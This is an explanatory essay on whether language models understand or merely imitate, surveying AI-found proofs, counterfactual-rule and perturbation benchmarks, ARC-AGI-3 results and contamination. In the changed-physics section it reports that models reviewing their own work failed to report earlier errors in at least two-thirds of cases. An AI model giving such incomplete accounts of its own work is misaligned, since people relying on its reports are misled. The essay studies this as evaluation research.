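Human mathematicians also work largely by combining known methods, and they count it as understanding when someone sees that a tool from one area solves a problem in another. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, these results are evidence of fluid understanding, which lets a system find something new when it meets an unfamiliar problem. However, Xie examined only 38 of the 372 groups, chosen because their problems were prominent. Their proofs contained many new devices, but Xie found no new foundational theory or conjecture, both of which the greatest human mathematicians have sometimes produced.

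### Search with a checker

A program can also make discoveries by trying many possibilities and keeping those that work, as Google DeepMind's FunSearch did in 2023. A language model wrote short programs, a checker scored them, and the best went back into the prompt for the model to build on. After about a million attempts, one program produced a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. This result depended heavily on the search and the checker, so it is weak evidence about what the language model understood.

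This explanation fits most of the 2026 results less well. According to OpenAI's account of the August results, the model translated its proofs into Lean only after people had prepared the manuscripts, so Lean's checker did not guide the search. The budgets were also small compared with the number of possible proofs. If a proof depended on only 30 choices with ten reasonable options each, there would be 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, far more than any system could try in three hours. So even if the model found the proofs by searching, it must have been very good at choosing what to try, and a grasp of the mathematics is one possible explanation.

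The reply is stronger for the Riemann hypothesis. That proof exists mainly as Lean code, so the checker's feedback may have guided the work throughout. Alpöge's expertise may have guided it too.

### Does discovery need new language?

Harry Collins, the sociologist whose written answers passed for those of a gravitational-wave physicist, accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces. These include chess, Go and much of molecular biology, where people already agree on what the entities are and how they relate, and machines can explore the possibilities further than people can. But he argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that much of science is different, because scientists have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result.

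Collins gives the example of BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the data from the noise in messier observations. Collins thinks scientists do this kind of work as members of a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems, and that a model trained on existing language cannot take part.

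Collins lists solving mathematical problems among the things computers can do in a closed space, so the 2026 results do not refute him. They do show how much a system can discover without new language, since mathematicians had expected the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts. Collins also distinguishes people who can only talk about a field from people who can do its work. Producing a correct proof that specialists then study and extend is doing the work of mathematics.

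New definitions are easy to write, so the better test of Collins's claim is whether a community adopts a system's way of describing things. There are early signs of this in mathematics, where Xie used a lemma about simplifying logical formulas from one of the October papers to prove a further theorem about circuits. But mathematics has unusually fixed rules, so this evidence doesn't settle whether a model could do what Kepler did.

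### Proofs that give people no insight

Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reports from an October 2024 workshop at Harvard on AI in mathematics, where participants agreed that it made no difference whether a person or a computer solved their favorite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have the answer but no proof they can usefully read.

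De Toffoli and Duede think this makes the achievement empty. They argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, so a mathematician could check one personally and learn from its ideas. A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without offering any of this. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the related argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because people read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. They thought computer verifications were too long and tedious for anyone to treat this way.

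The quasi-Riemann proof went through much of that process within weeks, but the process has only begun for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear about it.

These arguments are about what people gain from a proof, which is a separate question from whether the system understood it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. They understood their strategy, and nobody supposes that the computer did. Conversely, a system might grasp why a theorem is true but explain it too badly for anyone to follow. The obscurity of Alpöge's outline is therefore weak evidence that Claude lacked understanding, and Dunn's ability to explain the quasi-Riemann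 proof does not show that the model could explain it.

Better evidence would come from questioning the system. David Holmes, a coauthor of the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, told Quanta that people traditionally expect an author, among other things, to be able to answer further questions about the work. Someone could ask the model why its proof uses sixth powers, or whether a similar method would work with fourth powers, which Ji has since shown it does. But the model is not public, which researchers objected to when OpenAI released the papers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Outsiders therefore cannot question it or trace its internal computations the way Anthropic's researchers traced those of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

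The proofs are strong evidence of understanding if understanding consists of abilities, but only indirect evidence if it requires an internal model of the subject. Even so, it is hard to see how a system could choose so well among possible steps without representing much mathematical structure.

### Which part of the training deserves the credit?

Even if these systems understand mathematics, that understanding may not have come from pre-training, SFT and RLHF. eWeek reports that OpenAI described the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. But reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), compute for a long time before answering, and may use tools such as code and Lean. People also chose the problems and edited some of the papers.

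Any of these ingredients could have been decisive. Even if RLVR taught a model no new techniques and only made each step more reliable, the model might rarely have completed a proof without it.

Researchers could test the three-stage pipeline more directly by giving the same problems, tools and computing time to two versions of a model, one with RLVR and one without. Yue and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that small base models, given enough attempts, caught up with their RLVR-trained versions on contest problems. No one knows whether the same would be true for a 199-page proof, and outside researchers cannot find out while the model remains private.

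A defender of the imitation argument can therefore accept all the results and still say that the original three stages produce only imitation. But leading models now go through RLVR as well, so someone who attributes the understanding to RLVR can no longer claim that today's leading models only imitate. Sutton's position is more consistent, since he had already made an exception for mathematics.

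### Checkable and open-ended work

Models' results in mathematics may also be a poor guide to their performance on other tasks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They still call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

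In mathematics, a program can reject a wrong proof however persuasive it sounds, and a developer can run the check millions of times. Nobody has a comparable check for a legal strategy or an interpretation of a historical event. Feedback on these depends much more on what people find convincing, so it has the same problems as RLHF when raters cannot spot mistakes. The same model might therefore understand number theory well and still mostly imitate experts when it advises someone on a lawsuit.

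Parts of mathematics are open-ended too. No program can check whether a question is worth asking or a definition will prove fruitful, and people chose the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. Mathematicians advising the company called the October papers "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

But finding a proof also takes judgment that no checker scores directly. Placing the Möbius sum in a family of sextic symbols brings no reward until hundreds of further steps are in place, and the model had to recognize the idea as promising long before then. If training on checkable problems produced that judgment, some of it might carry over to questions with no final check. The gap Kapoor and colleagues describe suggests that much of it has not carried over yet.

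## Where correct answers and correct use come apart

A model that explains an idea correctly and then misuses it a moment later is more surprising than one that understands number theory but not legal strategy. Several groups have looked for such failures by asking models questions that an expert would find equivalent to, or easier than, ones the models can already answer.

### Defining a concept and using it

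A teacher can check whether a student knows what a haiku is with only a few questions, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of questions a *keystone* if only a person who understands the concept would answer all of them correctly. Formally, let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that labels each relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and let *g* be the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of items such that any human *f* that matches *g* on those items matches it everywhere.

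This guarantee covers only interpretations that people have. A model might match *g* on the whole keystone but differ from it elsewhere in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. If potemkin understanding is common, exams written for people are poor tests of models.

The researchers tested seven models: Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The 32 concepts came from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and the keystone for each was its definition. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. The models misclassified about 28% of examples, and they failed 40% of the time both when generating examples and when editing them.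 The researchers report the classification failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate, so that guessing, which would get half the examples right, scores 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues report a case where GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but chose "soft" when asked to complete a poem with a word that rhymed with "out". It then correctly judged that the two words did not rhyme. The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

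*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition is doubtful evidence of understanding even in people. The post also criticizes the doubled scores and the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. When they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. They also give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people fail the same tasks.

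A person who understood the concept could still fail some of the tasks. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can do better without another doing worse) and no repeated numbers. For the psychological biases, models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the majority view of three experts, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements. Results also varied widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in generating or editing examples of biases.

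Another of their tests avoids the problem of disputed labels. A model wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate query whether each was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 2% and o3-mini less than 2%. The last two models reason at length before answering, which apparently made them much more consistent. It did not always make them better at using concepts. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason this way, failed 36%.

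### One rule, five uses

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model cannot recite a textbook definition. For 400 puzzles, Beger and colleagues added five more tasks:

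- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backward from an output grid to a possible input

The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the standard form, but passed all five additional tasks on only 21–58%. Part of this drop comes from requiring a pass on every task. A solver who passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models passed all five more often than the same calculation with their own scores would predict, probably because a puzzle that is easy in one form is also easy in the others.

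The stronger evidence is that models sometimes wrote a program that applied the rule correctly and then, in another task, accepted a pair that broke the rule. Each task began in a new conversation, so the program was not in the model's context. But a person who could write the program would normally remember the rule or be able to work it out again.

The models had probably trained on some of these puzzles, so Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new ones. On these, the models passed all five tasks only 1–8% of the time. Beger and colleagues kept a new puzzle only if at least one of two or three co-workers could solve it in the standard form. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't measure how well people would do on the other five tasks. The researchers ran most of the models at low reasoning effort, so the scores may underestimate what the models can do.

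GPT-5 showed a similar mismatch in logic. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested it on 256 syllogisms and had it draw a diagram for each one where possible. When the syllogisms used long random symbols instead of words, GPT-5 judged all of them correctly but drew the wrong diagram for about 10%.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

In base nine, 35 + 28 is 64, because the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. Someone who understands why carrying works can adapt the method, while someone who has memorized base-ten sums will say 63. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build 11 tests that keep the reasoning the same but change an assumption. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and PaLM 2. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, when it reasoned step by step. The last column gives its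 accuracy on simple questions that checked whether it had taken in the new rule.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers (base nine instead of ten) | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predict a program's output (lists numbered from 1 instead of 0) | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
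| Complete a set in the card game SET (one rule inverted) | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the instruction correctly but often could not carry it out. It also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are probably more common in training text because programmers often use them. Wu and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of memorization.

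But GPT-4 was doing more than reciting sums. Guessing would almost never give the right answer to a two-digit sum, yet GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4% after 16 worked examples. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist to varying degrees.

They did not test people, but they suggest that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules when rushed and could adapt with enough time. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a direct comparison of people and GPT models on a simpler kind of puzzle. When asked what *ijkl* should become if *abcd* becomes *abce*, both answer *ijkm*. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet. If *b* now follows *t*, for example, *qrst* should become *qrsb*.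 People remained very good at these puzzles, but all the GPT models tested got worse.

Newer models still have trouble with changed rules. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the laws of imaginary worlds from everyday descriptions. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. To pass, a model had to infer the laws, state them precisely, and then use them to make numerical predictions.

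Across the three models, 6 of 15 attempts passed in the force-and-velocity world and 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics. None of 15 passed in "Decay World", which had new laws in four areas of physics. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong there, but often got its size wrong because they went back to using real physics. When Zhang had them review their own work, they failed to report an earlier error in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one.

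The results are similar for other kinds of changed premises. *The Illusion of What If (2026)* tested six models on long chains of consequences from a counterfactual premise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were far from perfect. All the models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where consequences usually follow more stable mechanisms. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation (2025)*, changing the rules lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. The models tended to repeat what they knew about the real world instead of applying the new premise.

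*Executable Counterfactuals (2025)* separates two tasks that are easy to confuse. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input. In the first task, the model is told that the number is 9 and asked what the program returns for an input of 5. In the second, which is the true counterfactual, the model is told instead that the program returned 12 for an input of 3 and asked what it would have returned for 5. To answer 14, it first has to infer the hidden number. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the first kind of question but got fewer than half of the second kind right. The extra step makes the second kind harder for people too, so this gap is weaker evidence than a failure on an equivalent problem would be.

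### Changed word problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They turned 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates and generated many versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Anyone who can solve the original should be able to solve the others. The researchers tested open models, including Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models. Most of the open models did somewhat worse on the new versions, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

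How much worse they did is uncertain. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test on 15 small open models. Their scores fell by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 in the original study. One Gemma model's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. All 15 still did worse on the new versions, but each model's starting score came from only 100 problems, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov had already criticized the original study's statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (2024).

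Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy more, by up to 65 points. Even o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, lost 17.5 points. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of those from the last day are a bit smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five from the total.

This failure has since shrunk considerably. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations (2026)* altered the same 100 problems and found that distracting text caused a collapse in GPT-4o-mini but not in o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, another LessWrong post, reran the test with irrelevant details on leading models from 2026. Some of the supposedly irrelevant details could reasonably affect the answer, and the drop in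 accuracy was much smaller when those problems were excluded. A person might also use such details, assuming that a teacher mentioned them for a reason, but none of these studies measured how often people do.

### Removing the right answer from a medical exam

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A physician who had worked out the right answer would notice that it was missing, but a model that picks whichever option best fits the description would choose a wrong one. A clinician checked the altered questions and kept 68 in which the new option was clearly correct.

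All six models did worse on these questions. Scores fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini, 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 34 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37 for GPT-4o and 38 for Llama 3.3. The two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which suggests that part of the problem was answering too quickly.

The study did not test physicians on the altered questions. People often find questions harder when "none of the above" is correct, because they have to rule out every option instead of recognizing one. In practice exams, the best-fitting option is also nearly always right, so a model could learn to pick it even if it has the medical knowledge to reject it. That habit would still be dangerous in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may not be on the list.

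### Long puzzles and the dispute over them

Apple researchers, including some who wrote *GSM-Symbolic*, set off a larger dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

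At medium difficulty, the reasoning models beat similar models without extended reasoning, but beyond a certain difficulty their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspected that examples of the river-crossing puzzle were rarer in its training data.

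Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the failures came from the test. The models had to list every move, and moving *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at about ten tokens each is over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. The test also counted failures on river crossings that were impossible, because no sequence of trips can take six or more pairs across in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, they wrote correct ones. That is not strong evidence of understanding, though, because the program appears in many textbooks.

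The output limit does not fully explain the failures. A solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 10,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, yet accuracy had already collapsed by around ten disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models give the moves in stages, and the models still failed at around eight disks. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

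Occasional slips would explain some of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 255 moves (eight disks) without an error 77% of the time, 1,023 moves (ten disks) 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves almost never. A person who understood the method perfectly would probably also make a mistake in a thousand moves, but the researchers did not test people.

A newer test uses puzzles that don't require such long lists. In retrograde chess, the solver works backward from a position to find out what must have happened earlier. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 12 such problems, twice each. The model failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts, or 18 of 24 when it could run code. In some failures, it treated a temporary obstruction on the board as permanent. Pricope suggests that the web contains few worked explanations of such problems.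 But the problems can be difficult for strong chess players too, and without human scores it is hard to say how bad this result is.

### Slips, partial understanding and no understanding

Most of these tests either lack a human comparison or have not been rerun on current models. The table shows the status of each test as of early December 2026, based on published results.

| Failure | Later models | People on the same test |
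|---|---|---|
| Misusing a concept after defining it | No rerun; GPT-5.4 and others fail a similar test | Not measured |
| Applying changed rules | No rerun; GPT-5.5 and others fail similar tests | Not measured |
| Letter puzzles with a changed alphabet | No rerun | Remain accurate |
| Irrelevant details in word problems | Much smaller drop | Not measured |
| Correct option missing from an exam | No rerun | Not measured |
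| Long puzzles | No full rerun | Not measured |

A wrong answer may be a slip, in which the model misapplies a principle it has. If so, it should often succeed when it tries again. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 ARC puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. Beger and colleagues then retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given each of the five tasks once, and 20.2% of the time when given a single task five times. Most of these failures therefore reflect a general unreliability that repeating one task would also expose. Switching between uses of a rule added only about 5 percentage points.

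Slips cannot explain why models make more errors when a rule is unfamiliar, or why the errors lean toward the familiar answer. If a model were merely slipping, its errors in an imaginary world would not particularly favor real physics. The errors in Decay World look more like partial understanding, since the models got the direction of change right but not the amount. Similarly, the model trained on planetary orbits predicted positions well without having a single law of force.

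GPT-4's answers about chess with the knights and bishops swapped come closest to showing no understanding. It could say where those pieces started, but it judged openings correctly only 53.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even this result shows only that its method for judging ordinary openings did not transfer to the new starting position. That method may have depended on the usual starting position without being a memorized list of openings.

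A failure to transfer to new rules may also disappear in a later model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models sometimes mistook an unfamiliar game for a known one, such as Breakout, and could complete a level without learning how the game worked. Claude Opus 5 later did far better on the same benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The model translated some tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. Models had still solved only 6 of the 25 public games by then.

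## Tests that could separate imitation from understanding

A test can show whether a model understands a subject only if a model that merely imitates would score differently on it. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to understand or to imitate, and it then passes a familiar exam. If 95% of models that understand the subject and 90% of imitators would pass, the chance that this one understands rises only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. If it instead solves a new kind of problem that 90% of models that understand but only 20% of imitators would solve, the chance rises to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or 82%.

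The *likelihood ratio*, the pass rate among models that understand divided by the pass rate among imitators, determines how far a pass should move us:

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | understands) / P(pass | imitates).

The ratio is about 1.06 for the exam and 4.5 for the new problem. Ten independent passes on familiar exams would raise the chance of understanding to only 63%, less than one pass on the new problem would. If a single trick works on two problems, the passes are not independent, and solving the second adds little evidence.

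These pass rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Much of the disagreement about language models is about how often an imitator would pass. Someone who thinks a good imitator could often produce a correct new proof will treat such a proof as only weak evidence of understanding.

### Leaked answers and lookup tables

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, makes imitators more likely to pass. If the answer to the new problem has leaked, imitators will pass about as often as models that understand, so the result doesn't help distinguish the two. Even a suspected leak weakens the evidence. If there is a 30% chance that the answer leaked, and 95% of both kinds of model would pass if it had, a pass raises the probability that a model understands to 68% instead of 82%.

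The usual remedy is to write new problems after the model's training has ended. The model cannot have memorized these exact problems, but they may closely resemble ones it has seen. It could then piece together an answer from similar questions and answers, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval".

Text written after an event can also reveal an answer without containing the question. This is a problem for researchers who test forecasting by asking a model about past events. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that an event's outcome shapes what people write afterward, so a model trained on that writing has information no forecaster had at the time. Telling the model to ignore this information does not help much. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a model's forecasts can still benefit from later facts even when its reasoning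 doesn't mention them.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tries to prevent recall by turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical terms and asking models to work out the solution. A model can't rely on keywords, but the discovery is still in its training data, and it may recall the solution from the disguised description.

No finite test of behavior can rule out a large enough lookup table, because a table could store the answers to any list of questions. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible hour-long conversation. But real models have limited storage. A trillion weights of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, and a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below ten million would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, 150 times as much. A model of that size that reliably adds such numbers without a calculator must be using some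 method rather than looking up every sum.

That method could still be a shortcut that happens to work on the test. To rule out a shortcut, a tester has to think of it and then find a question where it fails.

### Controls from research on animals and infants

Psychologists have long had to do this with subjects who cannot explain themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles:

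- watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things
- doubt your hypothesis, and run control experiments for other explanations
- vary the test items
- find out how the subject produces its answers
- separate what a subject can do from what it manages to show on the test
- study the errors, and publish negative results

Clever Hans, a German horse, became famous in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine, since he could perform even when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. A horse that could count and a horse that read faces would have done equally well as long as the questioner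 knew the answer.

One good control may not rule out every other explanation. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it back down. Nearly all of them reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behavior. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bouncing to the other scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team objected to details of the new experiment and published further results. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this kind of exchange is rare in AI research, where reviewers tend to dismiss replications as "incremental".

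Tests can also underestimate what a subject understands. Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not look for a hidden toy, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers think that these infants do know, but lack the memory or coordination to search for it. Similarly, Hu and Frank found in 2024 that some small language models gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, yet did badly when asked directly which sentences were grammatical.

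### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games with no stated rules or goal. The player knows only which actions are available and has to work out the rest by trying them. This controls for memorized answers. The score depends on the number of actions, so it also penalizes blind trial and error.

In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public got one attempt at each game they played. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people beat each one, but people completed only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games. All ten players beat the easiest game, and two of 14 beat the hardest. To score 100%, a model has to complete every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it.

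Models went from failing this test to passing it within a few months. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

ARC Prize observed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game. Another, GPT-5.5, often had the right idea but did not act on it. In one game, it mentioned that two objects mirrored each other, then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model instead wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient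 even after models could solve the games.

This result is hard to explain as imitation, because an imitator would have had no record of these games to copy. The best remaining explanation of that kind is practice. A developer could train a model on the public games and thousands of others like them, and the model might then recognize familiar types of rule instead of working out new ones. Sutskever raised the same suspicion about programming contests. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

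Low scores can mislead as well. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write from one move to the next, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Much of the difference therefore came from memory, which the human players always had.

The same results show that a test can stop distinguishing between models. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the benchmark, but on ARC-AGI-3 Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. Some of that gap may reflect persistence over a long game rather than understanding.

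### Explanations, changed rules and mechanisms

A test that asks a model to explain a rule, use it and judge examples of it keeps the model from passing just by reciting a definition. It can also reveal when a model reaches the right answer using a wrong rule. Mitchell's group gave o3, Claude and Gemini simple grid puzzles and asked for both the answer and the rule. When their answers were right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people did so about 90% of the time. On a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 gave a rule that ignored direction and did not fit the examples, but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule relied on the numbers that stood for colors in the text version of the puzzle, which people never see.

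A rule that nobody intended can still be a reasonable reading of a few examples. The method also assumes that a model used the rule it states, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition shows that this isn't always true. The assumption was safer in the grid puzzles, because the stated rules nearly always matched the models' output grids, whether those grids were right or wrong.

Changing the rules of a familiar task tests whether a model can predict the effect of the change. The test works only on questions where the familiar rules give a different answer. For example, 12 + 13 is 25 in both base nine and base ten, so the answer can't show which base the model used. The altered task may also be harder for everyone, so how often a model gives the familiar answer is more informative than how many errors it makes.

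A bias toward familiar text does not prove that a model lacks the ability being tested. Mitchell cites *Embers of autoregression*, which found that GPT-4 made more errors on tasks whose correct answers were unusual strings of text than on equivalent tasks with common ones. The bias can cause a model to get an answer wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

Checking the mechanism avoids some of these problems, because two systems that give the same answers may work differently inside. If a model chooses its turns with a map, researchers who change the model's internal record of its position should be able to predict its next turn. In the taxi model trained on wandering routes, these predictions were correct 93% of the time. A model that only copied common sequences of turns would almost never pass such a test. But a model may use several methods at once, so finding a good method does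 not show that the model used it to produce a particular answer. Usually only the developer can examine the inside of a commercial model. ARC Prize, for example, could not read GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning or trace its activations.

### Models trained only on old texts

Current models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure what is new to them. Some researchers therefore train models only on texts from before a certain date and test them on later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, described the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

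Success would be very strong evidence of understanding, but failure would be almost no evidence against it, because nearly all the physicists of 1911 understood their subject and did not find the theory either. For example, if 1% of models that understand the physics would succeed, and 0.001% of imitators, a success would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 99.9%, while a failure would lower it only to 49.7%.

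Zahavy (2026) explains in *LLMs can't jump* that the test is so demanding because Newton's theory already fitted the observations extremely well. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein was instead troubled by a conflict between theories, since Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that a language model could find such a conflict and plausibly derive the final equations from Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks it lacks a way to come up with those assumptions, which Einstein reached partly by imagining physical situations.

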